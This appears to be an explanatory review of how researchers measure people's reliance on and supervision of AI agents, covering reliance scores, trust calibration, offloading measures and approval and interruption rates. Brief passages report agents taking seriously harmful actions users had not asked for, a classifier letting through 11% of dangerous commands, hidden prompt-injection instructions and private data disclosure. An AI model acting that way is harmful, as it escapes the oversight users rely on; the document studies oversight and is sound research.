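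### Errors the agent repairs

Suppose the agent reserves a room that is over budget and the traveller approves it. The agent then notices the mistake, cancels the room for free and reserves a cheaper one. A step score counts her approval as a missed error, but a result score does not. If she knows from experience that the agent checks its spending before it finishes, letting the mistake pass may have been sensible.

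Repairs also distort averages. The cancellation and the second reservation are extra correct steps, so approving them raises her score. Leaving the wrong dates aside, approving ten steps with one error gives 90%, and approving twelve steps with the same error gives 92%. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. An agent that makes mistakes and recovers therefore gives its user many more chances to be scored as right than an agent that completes the task without them.

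It would be better to record each error once, along with who repaired it (the agent, the user or nobody) and what harm remained. Cancelling a wrongly booked room does no lasting harm if cancellation is free, but the user still has to pay if the room is non-refundable. Some errors cannot be repaired at all. Wang and colleagues distinguish errors the agent can recover from, such as a badly formed command, from failures, such as disclosing private information without permission, which count as failures regardless of the final answer.

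It is harder to say how often agents repair their own errors. In Wang and colleagues' sample, something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, and no response removed it. But the sample included only failed runs, so successful repairs had little chance of appearing. Some of the failures also did not come from the agents' decisions. In 26 of 58 runs in one part of the source data, a content filter stopped the lead agent and the surrounding software issued a final answer that no agent had produced, so scoring every step in those runs would not explain their results.

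### Three sub-facts per claim

*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when people see or follow an AI's steps. In the study, 233 crowd workers used excerpts from Wikipedia to judge whether ten claims were true or false. The AI split each claim into three sub-facts, checked each one and combined the answers into a verdict. One claim, for instance, was that the General Agreement on Trade in Services is a treaty, that it was created to extend the multilateral trading system to services, and that all members of the World Trade Organization are parties to it. The AI's verdict was right for seven claims and wrong for the other three, where it had got one or two sub-facts wrong.

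Everyone gave a first answer, saw the AI's verdict and then gave a final answer. The four conditions differed in what else they saw or did:

- **Advice only:** participants judged the whole claim and then saw only the verdict.
- **AI's steps shown:** participants judged the whole claim, then saw the verdict with the AI's three sub-facts and its answer to each.
- **Own steps first:** participants judged each sub-fact themselves before seeing the AI's answers and verdict.
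- **Own steps and ratings:** participants did the same and also rated how useful each document was.

He and colleagues defined two new scores:

Step score = average share of a claim's sub-facts that the participant judged correctly

Evidence score = average share of a sub-fact's documents that the participant rated as the experts did

Participants judged three sub-facts for each of ten claims. The average step score was 0.73, or about 22 of 30 judgments correct. Participants also rated three documents per sub-fact as useless, partial support, full support or contradiction. The average score for these ratings was 0.64, or about 58 of 90 matching the experts' ratings.

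Participants judged the sub-facts before they saw the AI's answers, so the step score measures how well people check facts on their own, although He and colleagues call both scores measures of appropriate reliance. The equivalent for a traveller who delegates would be a test of whether she can find the conference dates herself, which would be useful but wouldn't measure her reliance on the agent.

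The table below gives the main results, including RAIR (how often people take correct advice after a wrong first answer) and RSR (how often they keep a correct first answer despite wrong advice). The last two columns come from the accuracy the study reports for each claim.

| Condition | Final accuracy | Agreement rate | RAIR | RSR | Followed correct verdicts | Followed wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
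| Advice only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 86% | 66% |
| AI's steps shown | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 86% | 76% |
| Own steps first | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 80% | 66% |
| Own steps and ratings | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 74% | 68% |

The group given plain advice scored highest and was the only one to beat 0.70, the score for following every verdict, which it did narrowly. The differences in RAIR could easily be due to chance. Participants who saw the AI's steps without working through them, and those who had to rate documents, had a significantly lower RSR than participants in the other two conditions.

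Only three claims came with a wrong verdict, so an individual's RSR means little. Even with groups of about 60 people, the 95% interval for the drop from 0.73 to 0.47 is roughly 0.10 to 0.42.

The study's conclusion that working through the steps helps when the AI is misleading also needs qualifying. It helped by about ten percentage points compared with seeing the AI's steps, but made no difference on average compared with plain advice, since both groups followed the wrong verdicts 66% of the time. The effect varied by claim, with accuracy rising from 9% to 26% on one misleading claim and falling from 33% to 15% on another.

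### Why visible steps raised agreement and lowered RSR

When participants saw the AI's steps, the agreement rate rose from 0.80 to 0.83. He and colleagues describe this increase as significant in their text, but their table of pairwise comparisons does not list it. The last two columns above show that participants followed correct verdicts about as often as before, but followed wrong ones ten points more often. This increase in over-reliance raised the agreement rate and lowered the RSR.

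He and colleagues suggest that the steps gave people an illusion of understanding. The structure of the task probably contributed, because for two of the three misleading claims the AI had got two of the three sub-facts right, so most of what participants saw was correct and led logically to the verdict. But a claim is false if any sub-fact is false, so one wrong step was enough to reverse the answer. Participants who had judged only the claim as a whole had no sub-fact answers of their own to compare with the AI's. Those who had first worked through the sub-facts could make that comparison, and their RSR was 0.65.

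Rating documents seems to have undone this benefit. Participants in that group reported a significantly higher mental load, and He and colleagues think tired or uncertain people may have relied on the AI. But the group followed wrong verdicts only slightly more often than people who got plain advice, even though its RSR was much lower. More of them may have started with the right answer and then given it up.

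Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found something similar with a web agent. In a second study, 12 people judged finished tasks using three kinds of summary. When the agent's answer was wrong, they recognized the error in 9 of 23 cases (39%) with a flowchart of its process and 15 of 23 (65%) with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process had looked reasonable. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

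He and colleagues also split the people who had worked through the sub-facts in half by step score. The better half had higher final accuracy (0.70 against 0.58), agreement (0.78 against 0.70) and RAIR (0.59 against 0.41). They took this as support for their hypothesis that accurate work on the steps leads to more appropriate reliance. But RSR was almost the same in both halves (0.56 and 0.55). The better half accepted correct advice more readily but was no better at resisting wrong advice, which checking steps is supposed to help people do. The study also didn't assign people to be accurate, and better fact-checkers would be expected to do better on both the steps and the claims, whether or not one helped the other.

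The evidence score also correlated positively with final accuracy (0.47), but not significantly with RAIR or RSR. He and colleagues acknowledge that the sub-facts were largely independent of one another. Averaging over steps makes more sense for three separate facts than for a booking in which the second step determines the rest.

### Trust in plans and their execution

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), the study mentioned earlier in which 248 people used an agent as a daily assistant, scored plans and results separately. Participants were given six tasks in a simulated environment. The agent first wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action, such as a payment or a search. The study varied whether participants could edit the plan and whether they could correct the actions as the agent carried them out, in a two-by-two design with about 60 people in each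 condition.

Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5 and checked whether the execution was correct. For each task, the scores are:

Calibrated trust in the plan = 1 if the user trusts a plan rated 5 or distrusts a plan rated below 5, and 0 otherwise

Calibrated trust in the execution = 1 if the user trusts a correct execution or distrusts a wrong one, and 0 otherwise

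Someone who distrusts two of the three flawed plans and trusts the other four plans is right about five of the six and scores 0.83. The scores are based on stated beliefs, so they measure trust more directly than reliance. A participant who couldn't edit the plan had to proceed with it even if she distrusted it.

The table gives the range of each trust score across the four conditions and the share of correct executions in each condition. The scores for trust in the execution exclude cases where a user's edits had made the plan worse.

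| Task | First plan's rating | Trust in plan | Trust in execution | Correct: agent alone | Correct: user edits plan | Correct: user supervises actions | Correct: user does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 0.11–0.27 | 0.44–0.51 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 0.11–0.21 | 0.71–0.83 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair | 3 | 0.03–0.10 | 0.41–0.60 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
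| Alarm | 5 | 0.80–0.97 | 0.86–0.94 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | 5 | 0.82–0.90 | 0.89–0.96 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.28–0.42 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.64–0.66 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

### What a score of 0.50 means

Scores for trust in the plan were high on the last three tasks, where the plans were perfect, and low on the first three, where they were flawed. A user who trusted every unedited plan would score 1 on each of the last three tasks and 0 on each of the first three, for an average of 0.50, which was also the observed average. Participants who could not edit the plans trusted about 87% of both the flawed and the perfect ones, showing no sign that they could tell them apart.

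If a user can't tell good plans from bad, her expected score depends on how often she trusts plans (*t*) and what share of the plans are perfect (*b*):

Expected score = *b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *t*)

With half the plans perfect, this comes to 0.50 for any trust rate *t*. If five out of six plans were perfect, the same people, trusting 87% of all plans, would score about 0.75. Readers could conclude that users had become much better calibrated, when only the agent had changed. Reporting the two trust rates separately, or the difference between them (about zero here), avoids this.

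Trust in the execution was better, with an average score of 0.64 across all participants. Trusting every execution would have scored 0.52, because 52% of executions were correct. Participants could apparently tell success from failure to some extent after seeing the agent act. The Japan trip was an exception. When the agent worked alone, it nearly always chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request, and well over half of the participants who watched this still trusted the outcome.

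The Japan trip also shows a problem with scoring trust in plans. Its plan got a perfect rating, so anyone who trusted it counted as well calibrated, although the agent alone delivered a correct result only 6% of the time. The credit card plan was rated 3 because it lacked a step for looking up the full card number, so participants who trusted it counted as miscalibrated, even though the agent alone got a correct result 78% of the time. Participants were asked whether the plan would lead to a correct outcome, and for these two tasks the answer that counted as well calibrated was usually wrong.

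Over the whole study, about two-thirds of perfect plans led to correct executions, compared with 59% of plans rated 3 or 4 and 2% of those rated 1 or 2. A rating below 3 strongly predicted failure, but among plans rated 3 or higher, quality was a weak predictor of the result, so a study of reliance needs to score both the plan and the result.

### What users' involvement did to accuracy

Involving users made no significant difference to accuracy on average. It raised accuracy on some tasks and lowered it on others, and much of this variation depended on the details of the tasks.

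Editing helped with the currency exchange, where the user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars. The agent had put both transactions into one main step, and since each main step became a single action, it carried out only the first. Users could fix this by splitting the step, but few did. Those who could only supervise the actions could not add the missing transaction, and none succeeded. Counting their failures as over-reliance would be unfair, because about half of the participants did not trust the outcome and could not change it.

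Editing also lowered the average rating of all three plans that had started out perfect, and it significantly reduced correct executions for the alarm task. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", which was the best approach for half the tasks.

Supervising the actions helped most with the Japan trip, where users could reject the unsuitable itinerary. The share of correct executions rose from 6% to 23% without plan editing and from 3% to 22% with it. The improvement was significant, but more than three-quarters of executions were still incorrect.

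Supervision can look much more harmful when researchers score the agent's sequence of actions than when they score the result. He and colleagues also checked whether the agent's actions exactly matched a reference sequence. For the TV repair, user supervision reduced exact matches from 44% to 12% when nobody had edited the plan, but correct results fell only from 44% to 42%. The users had added searches and retries that did no harm.

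### Evidence from GPT-3.5-era systems

Both experiments used models that were already old when the papers appeared. The fact-checking AI used GPT-3.5 to split the claims and a smaller open model, flan-t5-xl, to check them, and He and colleagues collected the data around January 2024. The daily assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo. In 48.5% of the cases where it failed despite a perfect plan, it could not produce a valid action. Newer agents probably make fewer errors of this kind, so the accuracy figures and the benefits of user involvement may not apply to them.

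The trust and reliance scores do not transfer directly either, because they depend on how often the AI is right and how easy its mistakes are to spot. A better agent would raise the score of a user who trusts everything. It would also leave fewer errors to test her on, and those errors might be harder to notice. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-4o, in their study of summaries, and people still accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable. In their final study, also with 12 people, a redesigned display helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the original display.

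The tasks were also short. The claims had three sub-facts and the assistant's tasks needed two to four actions, whereas in Wang and colleagues' sample the failed runs of one hand-built team of agents had a median of 33 steps. A user can realistically read all three sub-facts, but she is likely to skip some steps in a run of thirty. If she doesn't reject a step, she may have judged it correct or never looked at it.

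## Measuring how much of the work is handed over

Researchers can also measure how much of the work the agent did. This does not require a first answer, an answer key, or a guess about which steps the user looked at. Researchers have measured the agent's share of the finished text or code, its share of the operations, and the share of the user's effort it saved.

### Share of text and code

The simplest measure is the share of the final product that the AI wrote:

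Share of output = AI-written characters or lines in the final version ÷ all characters or lines in the final version

Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, measured reliance by counting characters in short essays by 149 people in India and the United States. Participants who first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values relied on its text 20% less on average, but not if the chart also compared those values with their own. The drop doesn't show that people had been relying on the AI too much, because the essays were about personal topics such as a favourite food, where no suggestion is right or wrong.

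To calculate the share, researchers have to know who wrote what. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) replays 1,447 writing sessions in which the editor had tagged every insertion as the writer's or the AI's, and tracks which characters survived. But if a writer rephrases a suggestion instead of copying it, her measured share is zero. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) measured how closely 47 people's answers about a short story resembled an AI's suggestion. They also scored answers written without AI against the same suggestion, because any two answers about the same story will share some words. They had checked the suggestions for accuracy. They call the resemblance "adoption", which may or may not be over-reliance.

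In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who use coding agents on public projects. They report three ratios that are easy to confuse. Suppose an agent writes 200 lines and later overwrites 50 of them. The developer keeps 120 of the remaining 150, adds 40 of her own and commits the result (saves it to the project).

| Measure | Formula | Example |
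|---|---|---|
| Share of committed code | Agent lines kept ÷ all committed lines | 120/160 = 75% |
| Code survival rate | Agent lines kept ÷ agent lines present when it finished | 120/150 = 80% |
| Coding efficiency | Agent lines kept ÷ all lines the agent wrote | 120/200 = 60% |

Only the share of committed code measures how much of the work the agent did. If an agent wrote five lines of a 1,000-line commit and the developer kept them all, the survival rate of its code would be 100%, but its share of the commit would be 0.5%. A high survival rate can also mean that the code is good or that the developer did not check it carefully, as Baumann and colleagues point out.

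Agents wrote 55.3% of the committed code on average, but few sessions were close to this average. In 41.1% of sessions the agent wrote at least 99% of the code, which the paper calls vibe coding, and in 25.0% it wrote none.

The measured share of work handed over also depends on the unit counted. A security scanner flagged 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines in vibe-coded commits, 0.15 in mixed commits, 0.12 in human-only commits and 0.13 overall. If the overall rate pools all the lines, vibe-coded commits supplied at most about 6% of them, although 41% of sessions were vibe-coded. By contrast, *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that AI-assisted commits on GitHub tend to add more lines than human ones, so counting commits there would understate the AI's share of lines.

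Results also depend on how researchers identify an agent's work. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), humans made 87.7% of later changes to agent-written code. That share fell to 83.7% when the researchers counted notes that named an agent as co-author.

### Changes during a session

Ibrahim and colleagues propose tracking how much of the AI's output a user adopts over a session and scoring the AI's influence at each turn, though they don't give formulas. This can reveal changes in reliance that the AI's share of the final product doesn't show. In an invented example, one user adopts 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the AI's suggestions over five exchanges, while another adopts 60% every time. Both average 60%, but only the first is becoming more reliant. She may have learned that the suggestions are good or stopped reading them.

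They also suggest normalized edit distance, which is roughly the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another, divided by the length of the longer text. This can badly understate a user's contribution. If an agent drafts a 600-character hotel request for the wrong week and the traveller corrects "12 May" to "19 May", the distance is less than 0.2% because she changed only one character, even though she caught a mistake that would have ruined the trip.

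### Share of operations

When an agent acts instead of writing, researchers can count operations:

Share of operations = operations the agent carried out ÷ all operations

In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) studied a website management system in which users could carry out an operation themselves or ask an AI assistant to do it. They recruited 73 undergraduates to complete 16 tasks, such as editing a post or deleting a user. Twenty-three had only the ordinary interface, 25 could also use the assistant, and 25 had the assistant and were told to rely on it as much as possible.

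The researchers did not report the share of operations. They counted chat turns in the two groups that had the assistant.

| Operation | Number of tasks | Chat turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 6 | 0.391 |
| Delete | 3 | 0.386 |
| Create | 4 | 0.354 |
| Update | 3 | 0.250 |

In Dizon and colleagues' study, participants used the assistant about as much for deleting as for reading, though the researchers had expected them to use it less for operations that could do more damage. The differences in use between operations could be due to chance (p = 0.086). This doesn't show that people ignore risk. The researchers had built the website for the experiment, so a wrong deletion probably had no consequences for participants. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, starting with an update, when they were still new to the system.

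The number of chat turns is a rough measure of delegation, as the paper acknowledges. Three turns might be one delegated task with two clarifications, or three questions from someone who then did the task herself. Any task that involved the assistant had at least one turn, so the averages imply that participants used it on at most about 35% of tasks. It may be possible to count delegated tasks directly, because the system ended each task when either the ordinary interface or the assistant made the correct request to the server.

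About half of the variation in chat turns came from differences between people, and accounting for the instruction to rely on the assistant barely changed that share. If two small groups each use a different interface, a difference between the users could therefore look like an effect of the design. Having each person use both interfaces would be safer.

The group without the assistant also shows how much effort the tasks take without AI. Participants told to rely on the assistant made 43% fewer clicks per task than that group (5.71 compared with 9.99). But they took only 3% less time per task (46.6 seconds compared with 48.2), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of effort saved therefore depends heavily on whether researchers count clicks or time.

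### The Offloading Score

Most records of people working with AI have no matching group that did the same work without it. *Offloading Score* proposes using a language model to estimate what the user would have done alone. The calculation has four stages:

1. Software records the user's clicks, keystrokes and screenshots, and a language model groups them into steps.
2. A model identifies the AI-assisted steps, which can include writing a prompt or reading a reply.
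3. For each of these, the model lists the steps an average user would have taken to reach the same sub-goal without AI.
4. The researchers substitute these human steps into the workflow and calculate the fraction of steps saved.

If *n* is the number of logged steps and *m* is the number in the estimated human-only workflow, then:

Offloading Score = (*m* − *n*) ÷ *m*

Suppose the traveller logs 12 steps while arranging her Lisbon trip. She does eight herself, such as checking her calendar and paying. In the other four, she uses AI to find a flight, compare hotels, plan the transfer and draft an expense claim. If each of those four would have taken her five steps without AI, the human-only workflow has 8 + 4 × 5 = 28 steps. She saved 28 − 12 = 16 steps, so her score is 16/28, or 57%.

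The count of 12 includes the four AI-assisted steps because asking the AI and reading its answers also take effort. The score therefore differs from the share of her steps that involved AI (4/12, or 33%) and from the share of the human-only workflow that those steps replaced (20/28, or 71%).

The score cannot show when delegation wastes effort. Its definition replaces every AI-assisted step with at least one human step, so the result is never below zero. A user who needs ten prompts to get something she could have done herself in three steps would still appear to have saved effort or, at worst, to have saved none.

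The score also counts work as offloaded when the user throws away the AI's output. In the paper's data, the estimated human workflows for AI-assisted steps were about as long when users rejected the output as when they reused it directly. They were longest when users were debugging or challenging the output. If a user rejects the AI's work and does the job herself, the score could therefore count the job as offloaded even though it already appears among her own steps.

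### Validation with 40 developers

The paper tested the score on 40 freelance developers who built small web applications with AI tools of their choice. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research suggests that people rely more on tools under time pressure, so the score, if valid, should be higher in the one-hour group.

| Measure | One hour | Four hours | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading Score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
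| Share of AI-written code | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| Share of steps that were AI-assisted | 16.4% | 9.7% | 0.03 |

The average Offloading Score was 46% higher under time pressure (the abstract says 43%). The share of AI-written code was almost three times as high, but it varied so much between people that the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

This is weak evidence that the Offloading Score is the better measure. The paper did not test whether one measure separated the groups better than the other. It also reports a correlation of only 0.17 between the time limit and the share of AI-written code, which for 40 people implies a p-value of about 0.29, not 0.072. The code measure was probably also noisy, because the researchers had to use typing, pasting and screenshots to infer who wrote each line, and they counted code as the AI's only when the evidence was strong.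 A log of an agent's edits, like those Baumann and colleagues used, would show more directly which lines the agent wrote.

The last row of the table is a bigger challenge to the method. The share of AI-assisted steps also separated the groups, and calculating it doesn't require estimating what people would have done alone. Both groups averaged about the same number of AI-assisted steps (17 and 18), but the one-hour group averaged fewer steps of their own (132 compared with 157). Reliance may have been higher under time pressure partly because people had less time for their own testing and polishing.

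### How far to trust the human-only workflow

The score is sensitive to the estimated number of human steps. If each of the traveller's four AI-assisted steps replaced three human steps instead of five, her score would fall from 57% to 40%. If each replaced eight, it would rise to 70%.

The researchers checked the estimates in several ways. Twenty participants each rated five of the human alternatives generated for their own work, and rated about 85% of them at least passable (3 or more out of 5). Generated workflows resembled recordings of people doing the same task more than recordings of other tasks. Scores changed little when the researchers used a different model or paraphrased some of the steps.

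None of these checks shows that the number of steps is right. Nine steps can be a plausible way to reach a goal even if most people would need four, and two models can make the same overestimate. In one published example, a developer accepted the AI's changes to make a page work on phones. In the human-only workflow, the model replaced this single step with nine, including testing the page in a browser, running automated checks and committing the code. If the developer also did some of those steps later, the workflow counts them twice.

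The estimate also assumes an average user and treats all steps as equally demanding. An expert might need two steps where a novice needs ten. Some people could not do the task at all without AI, such as a developer who used it to build a feature she didn't know how to write, so there may be no realistic human-only workflow to compare with.

The score is most useful for comparing groups that do the same task, because errors in the estimate are then more likely to affect both groups equally. To treat 57% as the effort one person saved, researchers would need to check the estimate against people doing the task without AI, as Dizon and colleagues could with their control group.

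### Pairing the share with quality and stakes

The traveller's 57% would be reasonable if the AI reliably finds flights and hotels that she can cancel for free. It would be over-reliance if the AI often gets the dates wrong and her tickets are non-refundable. It could be under-reliance if the AI would also have handled most of her other eight steps well. The formula gives the same result in all three cases because it includes neither the AI's reliability on the task nor the consequences of an error.

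The share of work handed over is easier to judge when paired with a measure of quality. Vibe-coded commits had almost four times the vulnerability rate of human-only commits, which is a reason to suspect over-reliance. But developers chose when to let the agent write everything, so differences between projects may explain part of the gap. The stakes also matter, since a vulnerability that may harm nobody in a weekend game could be very costly in a payment system.

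*Offloading Score* compares developers' scores with their answers to ten questions about how their own programs worked. Developers who offloaded more understood slightly less, but the correlation was only −0.145, which could easily be due to chance. It strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers left out 11 people who had fairly high scores and good understanding. Removing people who don't fit a trend will usually strengthen it, so the stronger correlation is poor evidence for the paper's suggestion that there is a cut-off above which offloading counts as over-reliance. Five of those 11 had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, and the researchers considered their reliance appropriate. Of seven developers with high scores and poor understanding, four said they could have done the work themselves but used AI out of habit or to save time.

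Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by whether the user achieves her goal. She over-relies if she uses the AI and fails, and under-relies if she fails without it but would have succeeded with it. This measure accounts for the quality of the result but not the effort it took. A traveller who spends an evening booking a simple flight correctly would not count as under-reliant, even if an agent could have booked it just as well in a minute. Recording the time she spent as well as the outcome would help show how much time she could have saved.

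## What approval and interruption counts show

Companies that run agents can learn something about how closely users supervise the work from usage logs, which record when a user approves an action, rejects one or stops the agent. The share of work handed over doesn't show this. The counts come from real work, on a larger scale than any experiment, but the logs usually have no record of the correct choice to compare with the user's.

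### Seven events in a usage log

| Event | What happens | On the Lisbon trip |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The user accepts an approval prompt | She lets the agent buy the ticket |
| Rejection | The user refuses an action or undoes finished work | She refuses the purchase |
| Automatic approval | A rule or setting lets an action through without a prompt | She has ticked "don't ask again" for hotel searches |
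| Interruption | The user stops the agent before it finishes | She presses stop while it fills in a form |
| Correction | The user tells the agent what to change | She writes that the conference is a week earlier |
| Takeover | The user does the remaining work herself | She books the hotel on her own |
| Agent's question | The agent pauses to ask for information or a choice | It asks whether she has hand luggage only |

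Rejections, interruptions, corrections and takeovers are interventions. The other three are not.

Researchers classify these events differently. *SWE-chat*, the collection of coding sessions by Baumann and colleagues, counts a message as a correction if it supplies missing information. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, excludes messages that supply information the agent could not have had. If the traveller mentions halfway through that she has a loyalty card, her message could be a correction under the first definition and an ordinary reply under the second.

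An intervention rate can change tenfold depending on which events count as interventions. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does from a user's prompt until it next stops. Users objected to the agent's work after another 45.7% of turns. The intervention rate for these sessions is therefore 4.5% if only interruptions count, or 50.2% if objections count too.

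Takeovers are the hardest to count. A user who gives up on the agent may just close the window. Such a session may be missing from Baumann and colleagues' data, because users who abandon all of an agent's output don't save its log with the code.

Approval counts also miss checking that happens later. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, distinguish auditing an agent's work afterwards from monitoring it in real time and steering it. A developer who approves everything automatically but reads every changed line before saving would appear, from her approvals alone, not to have supervised the agent at all.

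### Per action, turn, session or hour

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions. Suppose a developer has ten such sessions in a month and interrupts the agent four times. Later, she writes longer instructions, so the agent does the same number of actions in half as many turns. The agent also works twice as fast, and she interrupts it three times.

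| Interruption rate | First month | Later month |
|---|---|---|
| Per action | 4/400 = 1% | 3/400 = 0.75% |
| Per turn | 4/40 = 10% | 3/20 = 15% |
| Per session | 4/10 = 0.4 | 3/10 = 0.3 |
| Per hour of agent work | 4/5 = 0.8 | 3/2.5 = 1.2 |

She interrupts less often, but two of the four rates go up.

The rate per turn is especially sensitive to the length of turns. If each action has the same small chance *p* of provoking an interruption, independently of the others, then for a turn of *k* actions:

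Chance of an interruption = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 0.5%, users would interrupt 4.9% of ten-action turns and 9.5% of twenty-action turns. A study could report that the interruption rate had nearly doubled even though users were no quicker to stop the agent.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* treats a turn as a run of activity between human inputs. If clicking an approval prompt counts as input, switching on automatic approval merges many short turns into one long one.

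### Anthropic's study of February 2026

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used data from Claude Code and the company's API. Among Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose in the same group, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

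Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users check each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt the agent. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong.

Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These figures aren't directly comparable with the interruption rates. At four turns per session, interrupting 9% of turns means fewer than 0.4 interruptions per session, so the staff figures must either include other kinds of intervention or come from much longer sessions.

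On the API, 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks involved a human in some way, compared with 67% on complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

The study also lists the most common reasons why users interrupted:

| Reason | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
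| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the first reason clearly includes catching mistakes, and it also covers supplying information the agent lacked. If these shares applied to experienced users, those users would be supplying context or corrections in about 3% of turns, plus any such cases among the 32% of interruptions with other reasons. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests how web agents cope when a user interrupts to add a detail, fix a mistake in her own request or withdraw a condition. The agent need not have done anything wrong in any of these three cases.

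Anthropic also found that Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann and colleagues found the reverse. The agent asked questions in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The two studies may have counted different things. The example of a question in *SWE-chat* is a call to a dedicated tool that presents the user with options, whereas Anthropic's list of reasons for stopping includes requests for passwords and test results.

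### Labels assigned by a model

Claude judged the reasons for interruptions, how complex tasks were, whether they succeeded and whether a human was involved. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the data by hand, though they validated some labels against internal data. In those checks, Claude was nearly always correct when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. These errors could make the 20-point gap between simple and complex tasks too large or too small, depending on which tasks had more of them.

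The success labels may also depend on how often users intervened. Anthropic's later study of expertise counted a user's explicit approval as evidence of success and pushback as evidence of failure. If the February labels worked in a similar way, sessions would have looked more successful when users stopped objecting, so the increase in successes would not be fully independent of the decrease in interventions.

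### 97% of prompts and 61% of plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that, in actual use, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. Auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, a model that checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous.

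A user who approves 97% of an agent's permission requests may be supervising perfectly. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are for harmful actions. A user who rejects exactly those 30 has the same approval rate as one who rejects 30 at random and stops about one harmful action on average. Anthropic has better evidence of careless approval from an experiment in which most of 1,053 testers approved a planted dangerous command.

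The higher rejection rate for plans also does not prove that people read them more carefully. A plan contains many decisions, and a user may reject it because of any one of them. If users had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each decision, they would reject 39% of plans with 16 decisions.

Baumann and colleagues find signs that users pay attention when the agent presents a plan. Claude Code's action for leaving planning mode makes up 0.1% of all actions but 14.7% of those immediately before an interruption. This may not be independent confirmation, because some of these interruptions could be rejections of the plan.

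Users' settings also affect the approval rate. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The approval rate covers only the prompts that remain. If a developer is prompted for 90 routine commands and ten unusual ones, and rejects three of the unusual ones, she approves 97%. If she then writes a rule that lets the routine commands through, she sees only ten prompts and approves 70% of them, although she still allows and rejects the same commands.

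Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. The comparison across all sessions could differ, because it also depends on how often each mode was flagged. For example, if the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, such harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, and manual approval would look slightly safer.

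Anthropic has a commercial interest in these conclusions because it sells the agent, and customers who answer fewer prompts can give the agent longer jobs. According to the announcement, business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review, but those customers chose to adopt it and may differ in other ways. Anthropic's February publication described experienced users as actively monitoring the agent, while its August publication described many users as approving by reflex. These descriptions could apply to different people, and both support using fewer prompts.

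Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant prompts wear people out and that auto mode is a better solution. He points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. He worries more about instructions that attackers hide in the content an agent reads, and says Anthropic is making "big claims" about this risk.

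### Explaining the trends

A change in these counts has at least five possible explanations. Users may have learned that the agent deserves more confidence, or they may have grown used to the prompts and stopped reading them. The tasks may have become easier, the default settings may have changed, or the figures may cover a different mix of users.

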